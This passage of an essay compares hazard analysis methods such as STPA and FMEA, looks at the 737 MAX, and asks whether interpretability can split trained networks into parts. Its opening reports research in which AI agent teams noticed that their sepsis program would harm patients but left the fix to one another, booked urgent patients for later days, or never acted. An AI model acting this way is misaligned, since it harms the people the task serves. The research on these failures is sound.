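In each team, a project manager divided the work into eight modules, and eight coders wrote one module each. The coders couldn't message one another. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, missing 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for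 Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers attributed most of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which members of a group leave a problem to one another. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the assembled program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. On average across the five models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team's. The advantage shrank to 18 points after the researchers accounted for testing, 17 after they added noticing, and 4 after they added attempts to fix the program.

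The largest drop came at the final step, which suggests that inaction mattered more than ignorance. But the size of each drop depends partly on the order of the steps. The model reading the transcripts also had access to the number of patients each program had missed, which could have influenced its judgements. Its instructions did require it to support each judgement with a quotation.

The remedies provide a separate test. If the coders' main difficulty had been that their modules didn't fit together, letting them discuss the connections should have solved it. Srinivasan and colleagues tried several changes, including these:

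| Change | Gain over the ordinary team, in percentage points of cases caught | Share of the gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 | 74% |
| Safety document written by the manager | 15.2 | 6% |
| One coder as safety lead, free to change any file | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety document and safety lead together | 31.8 | 62% |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% |

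The gain from group chat was not statistically significant. Reviews of each coder's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole program. The safety lead had both the duty to check the assembled program and the authority to repair other coders' modules. The document worked differently, probably by making each coder more cautious.

A second task gave weaker support. Agents wrote a program to recommend 50 of 90 news articles, with targets for page views and for keeping false articles below 5%. Only about 45 of the articles were genuine, so any list of 50 had to include at least about five false ones, which made the safety target impossible to meet. Teams recommended more false articles than single agents, by 3 percentage points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models. But diffusion of responsibility consistently explained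 part of this gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

In a third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. The gap was clear for Opus 4.1 and present in some cases for Opus 4.7, but smaller for the other models. The effect of dividing work therefore varies greatly with the task and the model, and the model with the largest gap on one task had the smallest on another. A manufacturer couldn't infer from one successful division of work that the next would be safe.

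### Information that does not arrive, and information that nobody uses

A count of "communication problems" in a team would combine two kinds of fault. In a *hand-over fault*, the part that must act does not receive the information it needs, or receives it incorrectly. In a *shared-responsibility fault*, the information is available but no part acts on it because each treats the outcome as another's job. Cemri and colleagues, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), grouped the failures they observed into flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and gaps in checking the result. Misalignment between agents could include either fault.

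Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, came close to separating the two. They studied agents that work for different people but share a resource, and compared each team with a *coordinator*, a single agent that served everyone. One of their four settings was a fully booked clinic. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent had to move a routine appointment, rebook the displaced patient and tell them. In half of the 24 scenarios, one phone call contained all the facts about the urgency, while in the rest the facts arrived over two to five calls, which different agents might answer.

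If hand-overs caused the team's failures, the team should do much worse than the coordinator when the facts are scattered, but about as well when they arrive together. The following gaps are the coordinator's success rate minus the team's, in percentage points:

| Model | Facts scattered over several calls | Facts in one call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 35.7 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 25.3 | 0.3 |
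| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14.8 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 8.4 | 9.6 |

The hand-over explanation fits the first three models well, but not Opus 5 or Qwen3.8-max, whose teams trailed by about as much when no information had to pass between agents. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's teams failed a patient whose facts were scattered, some agent had all of the facts by the end. In 57%, the agent handling the patient had them when it took its last action. These agents often booked a later day instead of displacing a routine appointment.

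Opus 5's teams succeeded more often without a messaging channel (81.0% of cases) than with one (69.5%), counting only the episodes that both kinds of team ran. Agents without the channel could still read shared patient notes, so they weren't completely isolated.

Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers and complete the booking before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate across all scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Most of this improvement probably came from the stricter booking rule, since two other sets of instructions that included it worked about as well for Opus 5. An agent that prefers a later appointment has a fault in its own decision rule, which an analyst could find without examining its connections to other agents.

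In another setting, agents acting for 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Opus 5's teams achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for its coordinator and 7% for teams that couldn't communicate. The corresponding figures for Sonnet 5 were 12%, 32% and 2%. Messages clearly helped here, but many agents never sent one or took any other action. The share of agents that acted at least once fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol.

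Adding an agent to direct the others improved the Claude teams' results at every size. With an instruction to rank jobs by value, these led teams outperformed the coordinator in groups of four and eight, but not in the largest groups. In a related setting, four agents had to merge software changes before a deadline. Teams achieved 81% of the possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, while coordinators achieved 92% and 93%. Giving the Opus 5 agents the correct priority order raised their result to about 97% without a leader. This failure was closer to a hand-over fault, because the agents needed information about priorities more than a leader.

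An analyst can look for hand-over faults by applying guide words such as "omission" and "late" to the arrows on the diagram. Shared-responsibility faults are harder to find this way, because there may be no arrow, or nothing wrong with the one that is there. In the braking example, the driver may leave the braking to the car while the car waits for the driver, even though each has correct information about the pedestrian. An FHA gives each function an owner, but stopping in time depends on all six functions and the driver. Unless somebody is also responsible for making sure the car stops in time, each team can complete its own entries and leave the hazard to the others.

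### Identical parts in different groups

Wider interactions can occur without any message between the parts. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), researchers gave travellers a shared warning on a network where each journey time depended on how many others chose the same road. The warning led the main group of AI agents to persistently avoid the less crowded road, which lengthened their journeys. Of 240 human participants, 129 averaged under an hour per journey, but none of the agents did.

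The researchers attribute the agents' persistence to a combination of identical models and shared information. People responded to the warning in more varied ways, which may have spread them between the roads, though the experiment did not isolate this effect. Two other model families also shifted towards avoidance, but none of their runs met the researchers' full criterion for getting stuck.

Similar decisions can cause harm even when each is reasonable. Suppose nine agents share a service that can handle three requests at a time, and each agent makes a request with a probability of one in three. On average there are three requests. If the agents decide independently, the service handles about 2.5 of them on average. If they all respond identically to the same signal, there are nine requests a third of the time and none otherwise, so the service handles an average of only one. Measuring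 how often a single agent makes a request would give the same figure in both cases.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment close to this. Groups of nine agents chose between services, and each agent's prompt included a number. The members of a group all received the same number in one arrangement and different numbers in the other. The researchers used the same collection of prompts, including the numbers, in both arrangements and changed only which agents were grouped together. For two of the models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both arrangements, but the groups completed markedly more work when their members received different numbers.

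This is stronger evidence for wider interactions than an accident report can provide, because the researchers kept the parts and their inputs the same. It also limits what "concentrated at interfaces" can mean. No message in these groups was faulty, and an analyst could have checked every agent's input and output without discovering the difference. Counting such cases as interface faults would direct the analyst to the individual connections, where this hazard isn't visible.

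## Which methods find interface hazards?

To find a hazard that is not visible on any single connection, an analyst needs a method that also considers how the parts act together. STPA's developers designed it for this. Leveson and Thomas report that in every evaluation it found all the causes that older methods found, and many more. But much of the evidence comes from people who developed or teach STPA, and few of the studies compared an analysis with what later went wrong.

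### Reanalysing finished work

In *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015) applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes, for which the aviation guidelines already contained a worked analysis using FHA and related methods. *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes a related MIT report's conclusion that STPA identified hazards that the standard process omitted, particularly those involving software, human factors and operations.

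Matthew Squair, an engineer on the list, pointed out that the researchers had compared their own analysis with a teaching example. Ladkin (2014) replied that redoing a worked example is a standard way to compare methods, but was wary of generalising from the result. A teaching example only needs to go far enough for readers to understand the procedure, whereas researchers promoting a new method have an incentive to continue the analysis.

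Leveson, Fleming and colleagues (2012), in *Safety Assessment of Complex, Software-Intensive Systems*, used as their baseline a real analysis of a procedure that lets aircraft over the ocean change altitude where radar separation rules would prevent it. They derived safety requirements that the official analysis lacked, 19 of them by a later count. This is better evidence, but the STPA team worked after the official analysis was done. No other team extended that analysis using the older methods, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 19 came from STPA and how many from taking a second look.

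Other comparisons rest on the researchers' own ratings. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* (Zikrullah, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared FHA with STPA for systems made up of several interacting, software-intensive systems. It assessed each method's procedure, its treatment of interactions and the requirements it produces, and preferred STPA. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2022) judged the four methods for automatic emergency braking, using a model of what makes people accept a new technology. Its ratings can help a manufacturer choose a method its engineers will use, but they do not measure which hazards the engineers will find.

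In *Comparison of Hazard Analysis Methods applied to Flight Safety Systems* (2024), Diniz, Lahoz and colleagues applied STPA, FHA and four other methods to the system that destroys a rocket if it leaves its safe path. They rated STPA "high" for analysing interactions between systems and FHA "low". Yet their FHA table includes ground controllers making wrong decisions because the rocket sent them incorrect status information, which is an interaction between two systems.

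### Two analyses of a collision-avoidance system

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), who had developed neither method, obtained a more even result in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. They studied a car system that warns the driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond. One of them had applied STPA to the system in an earlier study. A colleague who had not seen the results then applied FMEA, using the same documents. They estimated that the two analyses took about the same time.

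The STPA analyst listed 22 hazards and the FMEA analyst 21. Eleven of the STPA hazards matched 13 of the FMEA hazards, because two STPA entries were broad enough to cover two FMEA entries each. That left 11 hazards that only the STPA analyst found and 8 that only the FMEA analyst found. The published percentages correspond to these numbers, with some hazards counted under more than one type:

| Type of hazard | STPA only | FMEA only | Both |
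|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction between components | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Software error | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Component failure | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| System error | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The STPA analyst found all five interaction hazards and the FMEA analyst found three. This supports STPA's reputation, but the difference is only two hazards. STPA also missed eight hazards, which contradicts the claim that it always finds everything the older methods do. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the methods gave similar results and complemented each other.

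Every hazard on the STPA list involves a signal that is missing, late, wrong, or stopped too soon, and none is a conflict between the parts' assumptions. Such a conflict seems likely in this system, because a driver who brakes during automatic braking deactivates the system, much as in the earlier brake pedal example. The STPA analyst considered an unsafe reset signal, which the driver triggers by braking, but rated its effect as negligible, reasoning that automatic braking would still prevent a collision. However, the reset might be what turns automatic braking off. STPA's prompts led the analyst to the right signal, but the rating still depended on the analyst's judgment.

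### Why a longer list can mislead

The matched entries in that study show that counting hazards is a problem partly because the total depends on how finely an analyst divides them. In the braking example, "no box for a visible pedestrian" could be one entry, or four if the analyst lists low sun, dark clothing, wheelchairs and parked cars separately. The conflict between the detector and the tracker adds only one entry, but correcting it might save more lives than correcting any of the four.

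Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, counted safety requirements instead. Their 21 students at the University of Stuttgart worked in three groups of seven. Every group used fault tree analysis, FMEA and STPA once, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. The students had two hours of training before each two-hour analysis session.

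| Method | Share of all requirements | Share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

The experiment's strengths are that the students did not know the hypotheses and every group tried every method. But groups worked longest when using STPA. If they had continued using FMEA at the same rate for 116 minutes, they would have produced about 40% of the original total, close to STPA's 44%.

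Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", but the three shares add up to 100%, so they show how the students' output was divided between the methods, not what proportion of the real hazards each method found. A group could raise its score by writing unnecessary requirements. The types of requirement came partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA. Each average is based on only three group reports.

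### The FAA evaluation

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024; reissued in 2025 with an administrative correction) describes an FAA-sponsored project. Thomas co-wrote the STPA Handbook, and Van Houdt was one of the project's two sponsors at the FAA. The participants were about 20 FAA specialists and experts from EASA, NASA, Brazil's aviation authority ANAC and the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization. More than 80% had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment.

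The participants learned STPA in meetings and workshops, then applied it to real systems that had already been through the standard process. The organisers then compared the results with problems that had appeared in service, which neither the participants nor the original analysts had known about when they did their work. The participants had found real flaws in designs, requirements, procedures and human interactions that the original teams had overlooked.

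Keeping the outcomes secret prevented the participants from working backwards from a known accident. But the comparison relied on problems that the standard process had missed, so the standard process could not do better than STPA. A balanced test would also include problems that standard methods had caught, to see whether STPA would catch them too. Thomas and Van Houdt also don't say how many of the known problems the participants found, or how many of their other warnings were false.

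Most of the published findings are the participants' opinions. A majority answered every question, and more than two-thirds of those who answered agreed each time:

| Statement about STPA | Participants who agreed |
|---|---|
| It is a stronger way to identify assumptions about people and automation | all |
| It adds value beyond current practice | all |
| It addresses important gaps and finds interactions that current methods can miss | more than two-thirds |
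| It is a stronger way to include human factors in a safety assessment | more than two-thirds |
| It would catch the problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably | more than two-thirds |
| It offers new capabilities for autonomy and electric aircraft | more than two-thirds |
| Regulators or industry should or will adopt it for safety assessment | more than two-thirds |

This agreement among experienced regulators is a good reason to try STPA on a full certification project, which this evaluation did not do. It's weaker evidence that STPA finds more hazards, because the participants had learned the method from its advocates during the project. About 70 FAA staff gave similarly favourable answers after earlier classes, although one was unsure how a regulator would use STPA directly.

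Thomas and Van Houdt also summarise 60 published uses of STPA in aviation. One, from Rolls-Royce, concerned an engine control system that had passed the standard analyses and flown for two years. STPA found a catastrophic failure with a single common cause, and 30 further causes of unsafe behaviour. Other aircraft later received control systems that had the same intended functions but were developed without STPA. On two occasions, such a system unexpectedly shut down both engines in the way the STPA analysis had described.

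This is stronger evidence than a survey because the prediction came before the events. But it is a single success that people noticed afterwards, and the summary doesn't include how many of the other predicted problems occurred.

Another of the 60 studies dealt directly with interactions. Separate teams of experts applied FHA and STPA to an unmanned aircraft that detects and avoids other traffic. The researchers sorted the scenarios in which controllers fail to coordinate into nine categories. The FHA covered none of the scenarios in five categories, which contained about 45% of the total, and missed 55% of those in the other four. It therefore found only about a quarter of all the scenarios. However, the list of scenarios came from the STPA, so the comparison gave the FHA no credit for finding any that the STPA had missed.

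### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known recent case in which a standard hazard assessment went wrong. Its flight-control software included a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

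Boeing had assessed MCAS with an FHA. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major, not catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the stabiliser movement and counteract it with the normal controls, or follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The rule against single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, so this classification allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor.

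Boeing tested this assumption by moving the stabiliser in a simulator and observing how the pilots reacted. The tests did not include a false sensor reading, which on the real aircraft also shook the control column to warn of a stall and triggered speed and altitude alerts. The crew in the first accident had to interpret all of these at once, and their manuals did not describe MCAS.

An FHA does not depend on knowing what caused a failure, but in this case ignoring the cause hid the other effects that the same false reading would have. Each of the main methods includes a prompt that could have exposed part of the problem:

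| Method | Relevant prompt | What an analyst could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| FHA | the function operates when it is not needed, more than once | MCAS pushes the nose down again after the pilots correct it |
| FMEA | the sensor gives a false reading | MCAS activates while several other alarms distract the pilots |
| HAZOP | a wrong value reaches MCAS from the sensor | MCAS does not compare the two sensors |
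| STPA | a controller gives a command in the wrong context | the pilots share control of the stabiliser with a function they may not know about |

STPA has an advantage here because the analyst has to include the pilots as controllers and consider what they know. But an analyst who assumed that pilots would respond within seconds could have dismissed the danger under any of these methods. An analyst of the braking example makes a similar assumption by relying on the driver to notice a pedestrian the detector missed.

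The FAA project's participants judged, years after the investigations, that STPA would have caught the problems more reliably. They had first discussed the accidents at length, in discussions that some of them could not fully attend. Their answers show that STPA explains the accidents convincingly. Showing that it would have prevented them would have required an analyst using it to raise the problem before the first crash.

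### Trials with known outcomes

EPRI, a US research institute for the electricity industry, tried to reproduce that situation for nuclear control systems. Matt Gibson of EPRI described the trials to a committee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (*Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, 2023). The researchers chose real events whose causes investigators had already established. They gave people who did not know what had happened the original technical information, and asked them to find the problem using a particular method.

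The first trials included FMEA, fault tree analysis, HAZOP and STPA, and every method had strengths and weaknesses. These trials were designed more fairly than the FAA's comparison, because people applied the older methods afresh to the same events. EPRI then helped develop HAZCADS, which combines STPA with fault trees, and tested it in the same way. Gibson put HAZCADS's success rate at close to 100%.

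Gibson did not attribute the result to a perfect method. In his example, an organisation's best people had spent three weeks in a room brainstorming without any method, and they still missed problems. The comparison suggests that searching systematically matters more than which systematic method is used, though Gibson did not report how many events or teams were involved or how many warnings were false.

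Thomas conducted a similar trial in 2020 with a cooling system that included automation and human operators. Separate teams of professionals applied fault tree analysis, FMEA and STPA without knowing about incidents in the system's operation. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, only STPA revealed the critical design flaws, which included unsafe automation, undocumented assumptions about the operators and flawed procedures. This trial comes closer to a fair test of interface hazards than the other comparisons with older methods, but it covered only one system, and one of STPA's leading advocates ran it.

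### Why analysts differ

Two people can use the same method on the same system and find different hazards. An analyst who has worked on car suspension may realise that braking tilts the camera, and one who has taught people to drive may think of the driver pressing the pedal lightly. Analysts may also draw different boundaries or stop at different levels of detail. Sulaman and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their comparison of STPA and FMEA, which cannot separate differences between the methods from differences between the two analysts.

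Thomas, Birla and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, describe an exercise much like the FAA's, with 59 participants from the nuclear regulator. They report that a small team with varied backgrounds can get consistent results. But the NRC staff who wrote part of the report warned that an analysis depends on the competence of the analysts, which the agency had no criteria for judging. Participants who missed a session became confused until the instructor went over the material again.

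Both regulators emphasise the need for an expert facilitator in their exercises. A trial that gives one team such a facilitator and another team only instructions would partly measure the facilitator's skill.

Suppose two methods are equally good, and a team using either one has an even chance of finding each of four known hazards, independently of the others. With one team per method, the teams would tie 27% of the time. In 29% of trials, one team would find at least two more hazards than the other, and a reader might conclude that its method was much better. With ten teams per method, a difference of two hazards between the methods' averages would be very unlikely to arise by luck.

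Researchers have run trials closer to this standard in human reliability analysis, which predicts how operators will behave in an emergency. In a study described by the NRC, separate teams used different methods to predict how nuclear plant crews would perform in emergencies. Real crews then faced those emergencies in a simulator at Halden, Norway, and independent experts compared the crews' performance with the predictions. In a later US study, also reported by the NRC, several teams applied each method, so researchers could separate the effect of the method from that of the team.

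A fair trial of hazard analysis methods would give independent teams with comparable training equal time and the same documents, without telling them the outcome. Judges would decide in advance what counts as finding a hazard, then assess each team's results without knowing which method it had used. They would also record false warnings, since a team that lists every conceivable problem will probably include the real ones.

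### Language models as analysts

Language models could make such trials much easier to run. A researcher could have a model repeat an analysis a hundred times under each method and measure how much the results vary, which would be impractical with human teams.

But a hundred runs of one model are less independent than a hundred separate teams, because a model that tends to overlook wheelchair users may overlook them in most of its runs. Models also make the problem with counting worse, because they can easily produce long lists and engineers then have to check every entry.

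Secrecy is also harder to achieve. A model trained on public accident reports has probably seen the 737 MAX accidents described many times, so if it identifies the single sensor as a danger, it may be recalling those reports rather than analysing the design. A fair trial would need unpublished incidents, or new designs in which the researchers had hidden hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* addresses the hazards that a language model introduces when it assists STPA analysts, but an engineer could know how to prevent those hazards and still not know whether the model's analysis is complete.

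### Missing trials for learned components

None of these comparisons gave analysts a learned component whose failures the researchers already knew. The studies of emergency braking come closest, because such systems have to detect objects. But Sulaman and colleagues deliberately assumed a simple object detector, and in their STPA analysis they treated it as a single part that could fail or send its signal wrongly or late. DeepSTPA's developers examine learned components, but they compared their method with ordinary STPA using their own ratings of both.

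The braking example suggests how a direct trial could work. Researchers could build the system and confirm in tests that it has four problems: the detector and tracker have conflicting requirements, braking tilts the camera, light pressure on the pedal weakens automatic braking, and the detector misses wheelchair users. Teams would receive the design documents and a description of the training data, but no test results.

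Such a trial would measure two abilities separately. The first three problems are interface hazards, which a team could work out from the design. The fourth lies inside the network. A team using any of the methods could list "misses a pedestrian", but to predict which pedestrians the network would miss, the team would have to notice a gap in the training data or know something about how the network recognises people.

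## Can a trained network be divided into functional parts?

An analyst who knew how the detector recognises people could draw a diagram for function 2.2, with boxes such as "find legs" and "find wheels", and apply guide words to the arrows between them. Considering "no output" from "find legs" might lead the analyst to think of wheelchair users, whose legs can be under a blanket, before anyone had tested the car. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study what trained networks compute internally and have found some structures that could serve as boxes.

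For hazard analysis, each part of a trained network must have a function that somebody can describe, because otherwise nobody can tell whether its output is wrong. Its influence on other parts must be limited enough for the analyst to follow the effects of a deviation. It must also reappear when developers retrain the network, or the analysis will be out of date at the next release.

Limited influence is a matter of degree. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system *nearly decomposable* if interactions within its parts are much stronger than interactions between them. His example was heat in an insulated building, where temperatures even out quickly among the cubicles of one room but slowly between rooms. Over a few minutes, an engineer can study one room while ignoring the others. Over a longer period, the other rooms matter, but only through their average temperatures,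 so the engineer can still ignore their individual cubicles. Simon thought people might be largely unable to understand complex systems without this structure.

Safety analysis needs a slightly stronger condition than Simon's. The connections between parts must stay weak, or at least predictable, even in rare situations. The link between the brakes and the distance estimate is weak on average, because the camera is level most of the time, but it is strong when the car needs to stop.

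### The same behaviour from different parts

Tests of a network's outputs cannot establish what its parts are. Suppose that two successive layers only multiply and add. The first multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W₁, and the second multiplies the result by W₂. For any invertible matrix R:

W₂W₁ = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁)

A network with the weights RW₁ and W₂R⁻¹ therefore gives the same output for every image as one with W₁ and W₂, although the numbers between its layers are different. For example, the first version might have one unit that measures upright shapes and another that measures wheels. In the second version, one unit contains the sum of these scores and the other contains the difference. If an image scores 0.8 for upright shapes and 0.6 for wheels, the second version's units contain 1.4 and 0.2. The next layer can recover the original scores, because (1.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.8 and (1.4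 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.6. An analyst would find a "wheels" part in the first version and none in the second, but no test of the outputs could distinguish the two.

Real networks have nonlinear units between the layers, which limit this freedom. Suppose the units replace negative values with zero, and an image scores 0.2 for upright shapes and 0.6 for wheels. In the network that uses the sum and difference of these scores, the sum is 0.8 and the difference is −0.4, which becomes zero. The next layer then calculates 0.4 for both scores instead of recovering 0.2 and 0.6, so the two networks no longer behave identically.

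Some changes to a deep feedforward ReLU network still never affect its output. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) lists two: reordering the units in a layer, and rescaling weights in ways that cancel out, as in the earlier example of doubled and halved weights. Neither would matter much to an analyst, since a part keeps its function when its position or scale changes. But *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that some networks allow further changes that leave the output the same. In the example, if no image scored higher for wheels than for upright shapes, the difference would never be negative, and both versions would again behave identically on every image.

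Once the individual units are fixed, researchers still have to decide which of them belong together. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria lead to one answer. They trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They looked for *circuits*, which are subsets of a network's units and connections that reproduce a behaviour. In all cases, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

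This ambiguity does not by itself rule out functional decomposition, because a conventional system has no single correct decomposition either. But designers build a conventional system according to one of the possible diagrams, so an engineer can remove the tracker and test it alone. With a trained network, the analyst has to show that each box in the diagram corresponds to something in the network that behaves like a part.

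### Three features in two dimensions

A network can also represent more features than it has units. A *feature* here is a property of the input, such as "contains a wheel", that the network represents as a direction in the space of a layer's activations (the numbers the layer outputs). *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can learn to represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called *superposition*.

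The triangle is enough to show why this matters for safety. Suppose part of the detector has only two dimensions for three features: legs, wheels and an umbrella. Their directions are 120° apart. To read a feature, the next layer measures how far the activations extend in that feature's direction. An active feature adds 1 to its own reading and cos 120° = −0.5 to each of the others:

| Active features | Legs | Wheels | Umbrella |
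|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Legs and wheels | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Legs, wheels and umbrella | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the next layer ignores readings below 0.6, it detects any feature that appears alone. When someone pushes a bicycle across the road, the layer detects neither the legs nor the wheels. If the person also carries an umbrella, the three features cancel and the activations are the same as for an empty road.

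The three features pass every separate test but fail in combination, much like the detector and tracker that never confirm anyone. Training does little to correct the problem if the features rarely occur together. If each appears in 1% of images, independently of the others, any given pair appears in one image in 10,000. The overlap therefore reduces average accuracy only slightly, and it concentrates the network's errors in unusual scenes. The toy networks were far simpler than a pedestrian detector, and the paper says it is very unclear how far the results apply to real networks.

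### Dictionaries of features

Researchers try to separate overlapping features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It approximates each list of activations x using a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero:

x ≈ Dz

Each column of the dictionary D is the direction of one feature, and z gives each feature's strength, which is usually not allowed to be negative. In the triangle, ruling out negative strengths is enough to recover the person with the bicycle. Legs and wheels at full strength are then the simplest combination that produces those activations, even though each reads only 0.5. No dictionary could recover all three features when they are present at once, because they cancel out in the activations.

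Researchers name the features by examining the inputs that activate them. They developed the method mainly on language models, but *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) applies it to end-to-end driving networks. There, the features might partly replace the intermediate outputs of a modular system.

A feature's name can be misleading. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a problem called *absorption*, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a feature for words that start with S may stay inactive for "short" because a separate feature for "short" is active. If a "pedestrian" feature had the same fault for people with pushchairs, an analyst monitoring it would conclude that the network had missed someone it had represented with another feature.

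A plausible description is also weak evidence that a feature is real. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which dictionaries trained on networks with random weights still produced features that seemed to make sense. An analyst would therefore need to intervene in the network, for instance by switching a feature off and checking whether the matching behaviour disappears.

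Dictionaries also fail to capture part of a layer's activations. OpenAI researchers replaced the activations of one GPT-4 layer with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million features. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then predicted only as well as it had after 10% of its original training compute. This loss of quality is smaller than it may seem, because models improve fastest early in training. However, a hazard analyst mainly needs to know what the missing part does, and the dictionary does not describe it.

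### Tracing one prompt at a time

A list of features does not show how one leads to another. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Anthropic researchers addressed this by training sparse features to imitate the computation between activations as well as the activations themselves, then substituting these features for parts of a language model. For a given prompt, they could draw an *attribution graph* showing which features contributed to which others and to the answer. The graph looks much like a data-flow diagram of the model's reasoning.

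The researchers made the substitute match the original model exactly on that prompt by copying some of the original's intermediate results and adding a correction for whatever the features failed to reproduce. Barez and colleagues report that without these aids, in a fairly small model with 18 layers, the substitute's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), reports that the graphs gave the Anthropic researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

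A quarter is useful to someone investigating how a model produced a particular answer. But an attribution graph covers only one prompt, and a hazard analyst needs a diagram that also holds for untested inputs. In the braking example, a graph for one image of a pedestrian would not show which connections become important in fog.

### Dividing the weights

Other researchers divide the weights instead of the activations, reasoning that training stores what a network learns in its weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the approach, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation it requires. Bushnaq and colleagues then extended it to a small but complete language model with 67 million parameters.

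They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one pattern, v, in its input and writes one pattern, u, to its output. A separate network predicts which pieces the model needs for each word of a text. The method then tests whether it can remove the other pieces, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the model's predictions.

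Testing every combination matters because parts can cancel each other out. Suppose one part adds 5 to the score for "pedestrian" and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a simpler test that only removes them together would classify both as unnecessary. Removing either one alone changes the score by 5, so Bushnaq and colleagues' test counts both as necessary. Parts that their test counts as unnecessary can be removed in any combination with little effect on the output, which is close to the limited influence that a hazard analyst requires.

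The results include the best evidence so far that a network trained in the ordinary way has parts. The method used about 10,000 pieces across the model, but only 205 on average for any one word or word fragment. When the researchers varied the number of pieces allowed from half to four times the original limit, the number used hardly changed. By contrast, the number of features found by the methods behind attribution graphs grew almost in proportion to the space available. The stable count suggests that the pieces reflect the model's structure and not only the researchers' settings.

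The pieces also crossed boundaries that the model's designers had drawn. Language models contain *attention heads*, units that bring forward information from earlier in the text. The researchers found a pair of pieces that attended to the most recent words across several heads, although a single head had appeared to do this. An analyst who treated each head as a part would have split this function among several parts. HILLS and DeepSTPA, which take their inner units from the network's architecture, could divide a detector in the wrong places for the same reason.

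The decomposition is still far from exact. When the researchers removed unneeded pieces at random, the probability that the model typically gave to the correct next word fell from 6.7% to 5.8%, a loss equivalent to cutting its training compute by about three-quarters. Removing every unneeded piece caused a larger loss. A deliberate search for harmful removals also showed that some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces matter a great deal. After 20 steps of this search, the model still behaved somewhat like the original, but after 160 steps its predictions bore little relation to the original's.

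Bushnaq and colleagues reply that such combinations are extremely rare, and that a short description that holds in almost all cases is more useful than a complete one. Preferring the short description is sensible in science, and the search does not show that a car would fail, since nothing on the road deletes pieces of a network. But hazard analysis exists to find rare combinations, and an analyst can't assume that the omitted interactions are harmless when a pedestrian appears in an unusual scene.

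### Networks trained to have parts

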